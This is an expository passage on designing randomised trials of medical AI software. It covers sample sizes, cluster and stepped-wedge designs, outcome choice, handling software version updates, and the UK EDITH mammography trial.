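Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials suit AI badly because software changes during the trial and its performance depends on the hospital. For example, they say a sepsis trial running in 2016, when the international definition of sepsis changed, would have faced "catastrophic confounding". But if the trial had randomised patients to both arms throughout, the change would have affected both arms, and the comparison would have remained fair. The new definition would have made it harder to count sepsis cases consistently, but it would not have affected the count of deaths.

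A trial's result can also remain useful after the tool is updated. *Health technology assessment of medical devices* describes statistical methods that use data on an earlier version as a starting point for assessing the next. If a tool fails because doctors reject its advice, a slightly more accurate version will probably fail for the same reason.

The broader objection is that drugs are a poor model for software. A pill has the same ingredients in every hospital, but *Beyond the algorithm* notes that AI tools interact with complex clinical workflows and that their effects depend on context. Angus and colleagues also stress the effects of screen design, user training and setting.

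*The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes an article in *The Lancet Digital Health* that takes the opposite view, that AI should be held to the same standard as the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Experts still disagree about how the drug works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. The comparison is sound in one respect, because a trial can show that something works without explaining how. But results for software apply less readily to other hospitals than results for a pill. Fosset and colleagues cite a study in which models for schizophrenia treatment performed well in the setting where researchers developed them but close to chance elsewhere.

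Because results depend on the setting, a single trial is less informative, but the alternatives are weakened even more. A study of accuracy on stored images, for example, leaves out the workflow and the users. It is better to run trials in several kinds of hospital and to describe the training and staffing as part of what each trial tested.

### Genin and Grote's critique

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, the philosophers Genin and Grote (2021) accept that randomised trials are necessary but argue that they are not sufficient. Randomisation makes the patient groups comparable at the start, but much can go wrong afterwards.

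One problem is the small number of doctors. Genin and Grote reviewed seven early trials, most of which had many patients but only four to eight clinicians. If a trial randomly divides three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three, there is a one in ten chance that all the seniors end up in the same group. The tool's apparent effect would then partly reflect the difference in experience between the groups.

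Experience can also change how doctors use AI. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote describe, less experienced doctors benefited considerably from AI and experienced doctors only marginally. Experienced doctors who were already confident in a diagnosis did worse with AI, because they rarely changed their minds to agree with it, and when they did, it tended to be wrong. Genin and Grote recommend randomising each doctor's patients to diagnosis with or without the tool, so that researchers can compare the doctor's results in the two groups. This design accounts for differences between doctors but increases contamination.

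Doctors may also try harder when they feel they are competing with a machine. One colonoscopy trial tried to prevent this by giving the control group a sham program that marked bubbles, faeces and other harmless features. Genin and Grote object that the sham program sabotaged the control group, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit, and that it exposed patients to unnecessary risk. They suggest having a person in another room produce the control group's alerts, although the trial would then compare AI with human help instead of ordinary care.

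Another weakness of short trials is that doctors are still getting used to the software and may later learn to ignore it or come to depend on it. Genin and Grote therefore want longer trials in which researchers study how a tool changed diagnosis and treatment as well as whether patients did better.

Nearly all these problems also affect non-randomised studies, so they are reasons to run better trials, as Genin and Grote conclude. Some later trials have dealt with part of the critique. The AI Consult trial randomised 103 clinicians, and CLOT recorded how often doctors followed the advice and why they refused. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, although doctors' opinions of the software can still affect how hard they work to keep patients alive. The effects of long-term use remain mostly untested, as the uncertain evidence on deskilling shows.

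### Sorting tools by the evidence they need

These arguments suggest a practical way to sort tools.

| Evidence needed | When it is enough or necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy data | The tool finds the same disease in the same kind of patient as the existing test, and clinicians use the result in the same way | Software that measures heart function on an ultrasound scan |
| Process data | Treatment works for these patients, and the doubt is whether they will receive it or receive it sooner | Software that recognises a heart attack on a heart trace |
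| Outcome trial | The tool finds milder disease or a new category of patient, or its effect depends on how clinicians respond to an unfamiliar result | An alert that a hospital patient is at high risk of dying |

In the American trial of the ultrasound software, cardiologists still checked the measurements, and they changed the software's less often than the sonographers'. Tradeoffs, a health policy news organisation, points out that all 3,495 scans came from one health system and that only 43% were of women. The main remaining doubt is whether the software is as accurate in other patients, and more accuracy data can resolve that.

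For heart attacks, trials have already shown that reopening the artery quickly helps patients. If software shortens the time to treatment without delaying other patients or causing many false alarms, a hospital can reasonably infer a benefit. *Enhancing patient outcomes* notes that experts disagree about whether a change in treatment is sufficient evidence for radiology software. Process data, such as time to treatment, are often more convincing when they show no change. In LungIMPACT, prioritising X-rays did not lead to earlier CT scans, so it was unlikely to improve survival.

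An alert about the risk of dying needs an outcome trial because doctors have no standard treatment to give in response. Fosset and colleagues similarly recommend trials before hospitals adopt novel or high-risk tools, but would let them use low-risk tools with monitoring alone if the tools' performance is stable and has been independently tested.

The same software can need different evidence for different uses. If a hospital used the ultrasound program to screen people without symptoms, it would find milder heart disease than doctors usually treat. The measurements might be just as accurate, but the hospital would need a trial to learn whether detecting this milder disease helped patients.

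## How many patients a trial needs and whom to randomise

The number of patients a trial needs depends mainly on how common the outcome is and how much the tool changes it. It also depends on the significance level and power, which researchers choose in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when the tool has no effect. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of the planned size if it exists. It is usually 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of missing such an effect.

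### The sample-size formula

For an outcome that each patient either has or doesn't have, such as death within 90 days, the approximate number of patients per arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients who have the outcome without the tool, and p₂ is the share who have it with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

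Suppose a tool cuts an event rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. The starting rate is roughly the rate of treatment failure in the AI Consult trial. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.0353, and the squared difference is 0.000016. A trial of this tool needs 7.85 × 0.0353 ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300 patients per arm.

| Event rate without the tool | Event rate with the tool | Patients per arm | Events in both arms |
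|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,400 | 520 |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 2.0% | 1.6% | 17,300 | 620 |
| 0.35% | 0.28% | 100,600 | 630 |

When an outcome is rare, a trial needs about 630 events to detect a 20% reduction, however many patients it takes to collect them. This helps explain why most AI trials that counted deaths enrolled hospital inpatients.

The last row is close to the rate of death or hospital admission in the AI Consult trial. During that trial its sponsor, the non-profit organisation PATH, hired two independent academics to calculate how many patients it would need to measure such serious events. Agweyu and colleagues report that the academics concluded that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The formula gives a similar answer, with 100,000 patients enough to detect a reduction of a little under 30% and about 200,000 needed to detect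 a 20% reduction. The clinics had enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, so enrolling 200,000 at that rate would have taken almost five years. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Trials of older tests are also often much smaller than the formula requires. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes one such trial, which compared two ways of examining patients with swallowing problems. Pneumonia developed in 14 of 76 patients (18.4%) after one examination and 6 of 50 (12%) after the other. The trial had 126 patients but would have needed 986 to detect a difference of that size reliably.

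The event rates in the formula are guesses, and if they are wrong, the trial can be far too small. Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, propose checking them partway through the trial. Researchers look at the event rate in both arms combined, without learning which arm is doing better, and recalculate the number of patients. In simulations, this gave the intended power without extra false positives.

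### When the tool changes care for only a few patients

A trial's result is an average over everyone in it, including patients who would have had the same care without the tool. The next table assumes that the tool lowers the risk of an event from 20% to 16% in patients whose care it changes and has no effect on the rest.

| Share of patients whose care changes | Event rate with the tool | Patients per arm |
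|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.0% | 1,400 |
| 50% | 18.0% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 19.2% | 38,600 |
| 5% | 19.8% | 626,000 |

If the tool changes care for only a share p of patients, the difference between the arms shrinks to p times its full size, an effect called dilution. The required number of patients is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so it grows roughly as 1/p². When p is 5%, the trial needs about 400 times as many patients as it would if the tool changed everyone's care.

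In practice, p can be very low. In the CLOT trial of blood clots in children, doctors started the preventive drug on the specialists' advice in 74 of 8,717 admissions, less than 1%. One remedy is to run the software silently on everyone and randomise only the patients it flags. This excludes most patients the tool could not affect, but the trial then cannot measure harm to patients the tool wrongly clears.

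### Randomising only the patients whose care would differ

A more radical remedy is to identify the patients the tool would affect before randomising. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) summarises a proposal for doing this from *Randomised comparisons of medical tests* (Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol, 2000). Every patient has both tests, and the trial randomises only those whose results disagree, to decide which result the doctor follows. The other patients receive the care that both results imply, because randomising them would provide no information.

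In an AI trial, a clinician would decide on a patient's care without the software, and the researchers would then compare that decision with the one the software implies. With the numbers from the table and p = 5%, the trial would randomise about 2,900 patients. To find them, it would have to test about 58,000 people (2,900 ÷ 0.05). An ordinary trial would need about 1.25 million people, roughly 20 times as many.

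Elzner and colleagues give a non-AI example comparing two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. They assume that the tests disagree in 8.4% of women, and that following the better test in those women raises the share who have a baby from 48% to 58%. The trial would test 9,286 women and randomise the 780 whose results disagree. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary trial would need about 111,000 women.

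The saving can be much smaller if patients whose results disagree are sicker than average. This is likely in screening, because most people are healthy and both tests clear them. If the other 95% of people in the example had a risk of 2% instead of 20%, an ordinary trial would need about 214,000 people, only 3.7 times as many as the 58,000. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, found a similar gain in one published example, where giving everyone both tests was nearly four times as efficient.

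The design can also show whether the new test is better for only one kind of disagreement between the tests. Hot and colleagues point out that it may be wise to follow a new test when it clears someone the old test flagged, but not in the reverse case. An ordinary trial combines the two effects, which could cancel out.

### The ethics of withholding a result

If the software marks a possible tumour that the radiologist did not see, random assignment may require the doctor to ignore the mark. This is acceptable only if nobody knows whether acting on the mark or ignoring it is better for the patient, a condition called equipoise. Equipoise may hold for a faint spot that could be harmless, but it is much harder to defend for an obvious mass.

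Rodger and colleagues add that staff would know the two results conflict, which could affect how they treat the patient and make it harder to recruit patients. Hooper and colleagues recommend randomising people before the tests instead, when nobody yet knows whose results will disagree. With the right analysis, the estimate is just as precise.

Hot and colleagues describe a related design, random disclosure, in which everyone has both tests but the doctor sees only one result. In one such trial, 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly had an ultrasound measurement of blood flow in the umbilical cord, and doctors saw the results for only one group. This design is easy to use with software, which can process every image and hide its output in the control arm. Researchers still have to decide in advance whether someone should check the hidden results for urgent findings.

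### What this design cannot measure

Randomising only the cases where the clinician and the AI disagree cannot show how the software changes the way clinicians work, because the clinician has to decide before seeing the AI result. In ordinary use, a radiologist might look less carefully at images without a mark, or tire of false marks and ignore a correct one. The design also treats the AI result as an instruction, although clinicians in the AI Consult and CLOT trials often rejected the advice.

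This design is a good way to learn which result to follow when the two conflict. But a hospital that wants to know what will happen if it installs the software needs an ordinary trial, in which clinicians in one arm use the software as they normally would.

The same limitation applies to BRIDGE, a design for testing an updated version of a tool. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*. The design reuses data from a trial of the old version for patients whom both versions flag as high-risk, and recruits mainly patients whom only the new version flags. They compared two breast cancer models from the same research group and found that the older one also flagged 46.6% of the women the newer one flagged. In simulated screening trials, the design cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. The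 overlap was only 2.5% with a third model, which was trained to assess breast density instead of cancer risk.

BRIDGE requires the two trials to have similar patients and the same outcomes and treatment. It also assumes that clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they trusted the new version more than the old one, patients whom both versions flagged would receive different care in the two trials, and the old data would no longer be a fair substitute for new data.

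### Patients, clinicians, days or hospitals

Researchers can randomise individual patients or, in a cluster-randomised trial, whole groups.

| What researchers randomise | Main advantage | Main problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The most precise result for a given number of patients | The same clinicians treat both arms | Taiwanese heart-trace alert |
| Clinicians | Each clinician works in one way throughout | Colleagues in different arms talk to each other | AI Consult |
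| Days or shifts | A whole department can switch together | Habits and queues carry over to the next day | LungIMPACT |
| Hospitals | Staff in different arms rarely meet | Few hospitals, which may differ a lot | Chinese stroke trial |

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which software advised a person who made the final decision. Just over half were in medicine, and three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases. Researchers randomised the decision-makers in 69% of the trials, individual decisions in 19% and groups of decision-makers in 4%. Only 51 trials examined whether the software's effect changed as people got used to it.

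Such changes can bias a trial that randomises individual patients. Suppose a program is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and clinicians who see its advice for every patient come to agree with it in an extra 20% of cases. In those cases they are now right 80% of the time instead of 20%, so their overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. In a trial where they see the advice for a random half of their patients, they might come to agree with it in only an extra 10% of those cases. The trial would then underestimate the benefit of using the program for every patient by 6 percentage points. If clinicians instead learned to ignore a generally accurate program, the trial would overestimate its benefit.

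Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that could measure these changes. In it, some clinicians always have the software, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing clinicians who have just lost the software with those who never had it would show whether using it had affected their unaided skill.

This design needs many clinicians. In simulations where clinicians came to rely more on the software over time, it needed at least about 175 clinicians to give a smaller overall error than randomising individual decisions when this habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. For a small trial, randomising individual patients and accepting some bias may therefore give a better estimate of the average effect.

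### The cost of randomising groups

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information than a patient of a different clinician would. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. A trial with m patients in each group needs more patients than an individually randomised one by a factor called the design effect:

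Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The AI Consult researchers expected about 90 patients per clinical officer and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.0056. Their target of 9,000 patients was therefore statistically equivalent to about 6,000 individually randomised patients. If they had randomised the 16 clinics instead, with about 560 patients each and the same ICC, the design effect would have been about 4.1 and the 9,000 patients would have been equivalent to about 2,200.

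The ICC is hard to predict. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* lists estimates ranging from 0.00 to 0.37 from earlier trials, mostly of care for stroke patients and people with incontinence. The highest comes from a trial of 34 patients in six groups, so it is very imprecise.

When a trial randomises hospitals, recruiting more patients at each one soon does little to reduce the number of hospitals needed. A trial that would need 17,300 patients per arm if it randomised individuals would need about 95 hospitals per arm if each enrolled 2,000 patients and the ICC were 0.005. Doubling enrolment to 4,000 patients per hospital would reduce that only to about 91.

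### How contamination biases the result

Randomising groups is worthwhile mainly because it reduces contamination. If a quarter of control patients benefit from the tool as much as patients in the AI arm do, a true reduction of four events per 1,000 patients will look like a reduction of three. The trial would need 1.8 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.75²) to restore its power, and the estimate would still be too small.

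Control clinicians may also use AI on their own initiative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such unsanctioned use among the threats to these trials. It recommends monitoring what participants use and randomising groups that match how people influence one another. For example, if colleagues in a department often share advice, the trial should randomise whole departments.

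Other links between the arms can exaggerate the benefit. In LungIMPACT, the median wait for a report in the control arm was 47 hours, so many control X-rays were still in the queue when a prioritisation day began. Flagged images from that day could then be reported before them. Part of the 13-hour difference in reporting time may therefore have come from making control patients wait longer. The trial spread its prioritisation days across each fortnight, which guards against seasonal differences but not against this problem.

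Hospitals can also switch the software on and off for longer periods. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned trial of fracture-detection software at four British hospital trusts. Each site will alternate between a month with AI and a month without it for six months, and the starting condition is randomised. A month is long enough for most queues to clear, but staff may keep habits they formed while the software was on.

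### The stepped-wedge design

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool and every hospital ends with it. Chance decides the order in which they switch.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Hospital B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Hospital C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Hospital D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

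Hospitals may be more willing to join because all of them eventually get the tool. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial that will randomise Brazilian cities, adds that a gradual introduction fits how health services adopt technology. The design also suits tools that staff could not safely use for only some patients. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a trial of stroke alerts at four centres in the Houston area, where the researchers feared that staff would lose time if they were unsure whether an alert would arrive for a particular patient.

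The main difficulty is that each hospital's periods with AI come after its periods without it. Suppose that the death rate at all four hospitals in the table falls steadily from 5.0% in period 1 to 4.2% in period 5 for reasons unrelated to AI. The average is 4.8% in the periods without AI and 4.4% in the periods with it, so a tool that has no effect would appear to prevent four deaths per 1,000 patients. Researchers have to compare hospitals within the same period or adjust for the trend in another way.

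In a stepped-wedge trial with four hospitals, there are only 24 possible orders in which the hospitals can start using the tool, and one hospital with an unusual year can distort the result. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes such a trial in South Korea. Recruitment finished in March 2026, and the investigators expect to submit the first results in 2027. A stepped-wedge trial also ends with no control group, so it is poorly suited to measuring effects that take years to appear.

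### What to compare the tool with

The control arm should receive the care that patients would otherwise get. If a hospital already uses a simple warning score, comparing AI with no warning would overstate how much the AI helps there. Suppose 5.0% of patients die with no alert, 4.6% with a simple alert and 4.5% with an AI alert. A trial comparing the AI alert with no alert needs about 28,400 patients per arm, while one comparing it with the simple alert needs about 682,000. But the simple alert, which may cost almost nothing, could provide four-fifths of the benefit measured in the smaller trial.

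The quality of usual care also affects the result. Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda's clinics already audited care and gave clinicians feedback, which probably left less room for AI to improve care. The same software might help more in a clinic with weaker supervision.

Researchers can measure the effect of a single feature by keeping the AI in both arms and varying only that feature, as LungIMPACT did with the timing of the alert.

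### Who judges the outcomes

Clinicians usually know whether they are using the tool, but the people who judge outcomes don't need to know which arm a patient was in. Blinding them matters most for outcomes that require an opinion, such as whether a diagnosis was missed. In a trial with 100 true treatment failures in each arm, unblinded judges who favoured AI could dismiss ten borderline cases in the AI arm and create a false 10% reduction in failures.

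In the AI Consult trial, two of the blinded physicians independently judged each reported event without seeing the software's output, and a third settled disagreements they could not resolve by discussion. But blinding cannot correct for unreported events. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. If a fifth of the patients lost from each arm had treatment failures, the trial missed about 12 failures in the AI arm and six in the control arm. That difference is small but not negligible beside the 102 and 94 failures the trial recorded.

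### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Some tools are meant to save work without making care worse, which a non-inferiority trial can test. The margin should be the largest loss that patients could reasonably accept in return for the benefit. The margin in the MASAI trial, for example, allowed up to 20% more interval cancers in return for a lighter workload. The number of extra events a relative margin allows depends on the usual rate. A 20% increase means four extra events per 1,000 patients when the usual rate is 2%, but 40 when it is 20%.

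In the sample-size formula, the margin replaces the expected difference. With an event rate of 2% in both arms, a margin of four extra events per 1,000 patients requires about 19,200 patients per arm, and a margin of two requires about 76,900. Researchers therefore have an incentive to choose a wide margin, so they should justify it before the trial starts. Without such a margin, a non-significant difference does not show that a tool is safe. Agweyu and colleagues make this point about rare harms in their own trial.

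Contamination is especially dangerous here because it makes a harmful tool look acceptable. If a tool causes 20% more events and also affects a quarter of control patients, the trial will on average find an increase of only 14%. Harm can also accumulate when each new tool is compared with the previous one. If each of three successive tools causes 20% more events than the one before, the last causes 73% more than the original method.

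### Composite outcomes

A composite outcome counts a patient who has any of several events. It gives a trial more events, so the trial needs fewer patients, but the most common event usually dominates the result. Suppose 200 control patients return to the clinic with the same symptoms and another 10 die. With the tool, 150 return and another 15 die. The composite falls from 210 to 165, a reduction of 21%, even though deaths rise by half.

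The trial of AI Consult combined return visits, missed diagnoses and deaths into a single measure of treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues say it remains unclear which primary outcome suits a general-purpose tool in primary care, where serious events are rare and no single disease captures the tool's value. Their composite was a reasonable compromise, but fewer treatment failures would not have shown that the software saved lives.

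A composite outcome is easier to interpret when its parts are about equally serious. The fracture trial will count inappropriate healthcare contacts, such as unnecessary referrals to a fracture clinic and repeated hospital visits. Events that may be a benefit of the tool, such as the earlier transfers to intensive care in the CONCERN trial, should not count as failures. Trials should report each part separately. They can also rank the parts in advance, as Hot and colleagues suggest, so that a fall in return visits cannot outweigh a rise in deaths.

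## Following patients for years while the software changes

Even a trial with enough patients and a sensible outcome may take years to produce an answer, because deaths from cancer or heart failure accumulate slowly. A software company can release several new versions of its product in a year, so hospitals may no longer be able to buy the tested version by the time researchers know whether it saved lives.

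The dates of MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, illustrate the problem. The trial dates below come from Gommers and colleagues, and the software dates come from NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography* and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

| Date | The trial | The software (Transpara) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | | Version 1.6.0 is current |
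| April 2021 | Researchers randomise the first women | The trial uses version 1.7 |
| December 2022 | Researchers randomise the last women | |
| December 2024 | Two years have passed since the last women's screening | Version 2.1 becomes available to clinics |
| January 2026 | Researchers publish the interval cancer results | Version 2.1 has been available for about a year |

A result on deaths would take far longer. The final mortality results of the ovarian screening trial UKCTOCS came after a median follow-up of about 16 years. With the same follow-up, MASAI's results on deaths would come in about 2038, for software that was current in 2021.

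### What an update can change

Norwegian researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the software on the same 117,709 screening examinations. Version 2.1 was better at separating women with and without cancer, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.928 compared with 0.908. It also gave the highest risk score to slightly more women, 10.7% instead of 10.1%. In a programme like MASAI, where that score leads to a second reading, radiologists would do about five more second readings per 1,000 women.

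The two versions gave the highest score to almost the same number of interval cancers, though not to all the same ones. With the update, 23 of the 200 interval cancers gained the highest score and 24 lost it. Among the cancers radiologists found at screening, 58 gained the highest score and 11 lost it. An update can therefore be better for some patients and worse for others even when the totals barely change.

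The invasive cancers that only the newer version scored highest were also smaller, with a median diameter of 9 mm compared with 13 mm for those that both versions scored highest. About half were of the lowest grade, compared with a third. These differences matter because, under the rule of Lord, Irwig and Simes, evidence about the old version applies to the new one only if both find the same kind of disease. However, there were only 48 of these cancers, and radiologists had already found all of them without AI.

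### Freezing the version

Researchers can keep the same software version from the first patient to the last, so that the result clearly applies to one identifiable product. But patients in the AI arm may miss out on improvements, and the product may be obsolete when the result appears. OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the AI Consult trial of GPT-4o was published in 2026. Researchers also need to be able to fix or stop the software if it develops a fault, for example if it starts to miss tumours after a scanner upgrade.

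The results of a trial of older software are more useful if researchers run the new version on the trial's stored images and check whether it flags the same patients. In the Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave its highest score to 689 cancers found at screening, and version 1.7 had also given its highest score to 631 of them (92%). For interval cancers, the figure was only 66 out of 89 (74%). A trial of the old version is therefore a weaker guide to how the new one would affect interval cancers, which are more important to find earlier.

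### Updates under rules fixed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem when it authorises software that will change after it goes on sale. Its solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future updates. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

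FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition of the guidance, details the three parts of a predetermined change control plan. First, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will manage data, retrain the software, test the new version and release it. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks. The guidance is not legally binding. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

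Such a plan could require each new version to be at least as sensitive as the last on a set of stored images. Passing that test would not show that clinicians still act on the alerts, or that treatment helps the extra patients the new version finds.

A trial can use the same approach. Its protocol would state which updates are allowed, what test each must pass and who decides, and the researchers would record which version processed each patient's data. However, a convincing test needs many cases. The Norwegian archive of 117,709 examinations contained only 200 interval cancers. Of these, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it. These data are compatible with a change in the share of interval cancers given that score of between about 7 percentage points down and 6 points up.

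If the software changes halfway through a trial, the result is an average of the two versions' effects. The comparison with the control group remains fair, because each version has control patients from the same period. But detecting a difference of four events per 1,000 between the versions would take four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of four per 1,000. Each version has only half of the patients, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

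### Testing a policy of use

A trial can instead test a policy, such as using the supplier's current version with staff training and monthly accuracy checks. This is closer to what a hospital adopts when it buys software, and the result does not become obsolete with the next update.

However, the result applies to future versions only if they are about as good as the ones in the trial. An average across versions can also hide a harmful one. If one version prevents three deaths per 1,000 patients and its replacement causes three, a trial split evenly between them would show no overall effect. The policy should therefore specify which changes would make the software a new tool. For example, a program that starts to predict a woman's future risk instead of marking visible tumours would clearly be a new tool, because it would identify a different group of patients.

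### Platform trials

A platform trial compares several tools with one shared control group and can drop tools or add new ones while it runs. The British prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE, which started in 2005, tested a series of treatments this way.

Testing several tools against a shared control group requires fewer patients than running separate trials. If each comparison needs 17,300 patients per arm, three separate trials need 103,800 patients, while a platform trial with three tools and one control arm needs 69,200. A tool that joins in the third year should be compared only with control patients who enrol from then on, because patients and usual care may have changed since the trial began.

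Testing several tools also makes a false positive more likely. With three ineffective tools and a 5% chance of a false positive in each comparison, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% if the comparisons are independent, and slightly lower if they share a control group. Researchers can set a stricter threshold, but that requires more patients. A platform trial also needs funding for many years, hospitals that can switch between programs, and suppliers willing to have their products compared with their rivals'.

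Even a platform trial could not test every small update. Suppose one version cuts an event rate from 2.0% to 1.6% and the next would cut it to 1.5%. Comparing the two versions directly would take about 240,000 patients per arm. For updates that small, hospitals will have to rely on accuracy tests and monitoring.

### Reporting the version

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard guidelines for reporting randomised trials to trials of AI. Researchers should state which version of the software they tested and whether earlier studies used the same one. If the version changed during the trial, they should describe what changed and why. They should also explain how the output contributed to decisions, and report any analysis of the software's errors.

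These details let others judge whether a result still applies. The Norwegian comparison is useful for interpreting MASAI only because the MASAI researchers reported using version 1.7. But CONSORT-AI covers reporting, not trial design, so researchers could change the software every month and still follow the guidelines if they described each change.

### How EDITH works

The British trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will face these problems on a large scale, as it is due to include nearly 700,000 women over about three years. When the government announced the trial in February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing of five AI platforms would start in April. Recruitment began in November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites. The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer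 detection* (2026) puts the number of companies at four. The delay of about 19 months was long enough for the software to change before the first woman took part.

According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), researchers will randomise clinic days, so all women who attend a centre on the same day will have their mammograms read the same way. The target is 660,000 women, split equally between three arms.

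| Arm | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Control | Two NHS experts |
| AI as second reader | One expert, then AI |
| AI triage | AI first, then one expert if the likelihood of cancer is low or two if it is high |

If the readers disagree about whether to recall a woman, another expert or a panel decides. In the triage arm, images with a very high AI score always go to this review.

Each centre runs all three arms but uses only one AI tool, which the researchers choose at random. EDITH therefore largely tests a policy of using approved AI, averaged over several suppliers. With four tools and 30 centres, each tool would have seven or eight centres and about 55,000 women per arm, roughly as many as MASAI had. With so few centres per tool, researchers could easily mistake differences between centres for differences between tools. So they also plan to run the participating companies' tools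 on stored mammograms from the trial, to see which is most accurate with each make of scanner.

The registration contains no rule on software updates. It lists the AI supplier and the threshold, but not the software version, among the factors the researchers will study. It had no protocol attached when it was last edited in November 2025. If suppliers update their tools during the three years of recruitment, the researchers will need a record of every change to interpret the results.

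### What EDITH will measure first

The two primary outcomes are the number of cancers found at screening and the number of women recalled for more tests. The researchers consider finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000, a non-inferiority margin they agreed with representatives of patients and the public. In an arm of 220,000 women, that would allow up to 440 extra recalls.

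Read literally, the registration requires the trial to show a gain in detection of at least one cancer per 1,000 women, which is harder than showing a gain above zero. If screening finds cancer in about eight women per 1,000, the trial could estimate the difference between two arms to within about 0.5 per 1,000 either way, before allowing for the randomisation by day. The researchers would therefore need to observe a gain of about 1.5 per 1,000, compared with the 1.4 observed in MASAI.

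EDITH could add most to MASAI on interval cancers, which are a secondary outcome. British women are screened every three years, so they have longer than Swedish women to develop an interval cancer. If three in 1,000 women in EDITH's control arm develop one, that arm would have about 660 interval cancers, compared with 93 in MASAI's. If EDITH found the same ratio as MASAI, 0.88, its confidence interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.98 before allowing for clustering, compared with 0.65 to 1.18 in MASAI. EDITH could therefore show whether AI prevents about one interval cancer in eight.

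If recruitment ends in late 2029, three years of follow-up for the last women recruited will end in late 2032. The primary analysis will come earlier, before the researchers have counted the interval cancers.

### Consent by opting out

Women learn about the EDITH trial from their screening invitation and take part unless they opt out. Asking each of them for consent, at 10 minutes per woman, would take 110,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work. It might also leave out many willing women who did not return a form, and the results would then apply less well to everyone who attends screening.

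The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* explains that women can opt out by phone, by email or at the appointment. Two experts then read their mammograms without AI. Some women have already registered a general objection to the use of their health records in research through the National Data Opt-Out. They are still randomised and AI may process their images, but the researchers do not collect their data. If they do not want AI to process their images, they have to tell the screening centre separately.

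This form of consent depends on women reading the leaflet and on the leaflet being accurate. The May edition of the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) described the AI as being as accurate as a human expert, while the current edition calls it only "accurate". The May edition also promised that data would not leave the UK. The current one lets AI companies access data from abroad to check their products, but not keep it. Women who agreed under one edition might not have agreed under the other.

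Opting out is unlikely to bias the comparison much, because women do not know which arm they are in. AI might cause more recalls, and a woman who withdraws after a distressing recall has her data deleted before the analysis. But even if AI led to 440 extra recalls and one in 100 of those women withdrew, an arm of 220,000 would lose only about four more women.

### Following women through registries

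Researchers will follow each woman through screening records and cancer registries for four years after her screening episode ends, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH*. Registries collect cancer diagnoses from across the health service, so researchers can learn about a cancer even if the woman has moved to another city or would not answer a questionnaire. Death registries work the same way. In INFANT, a trial of software for monitoring labour, death records covered more than six times as many children as questionnaires did.

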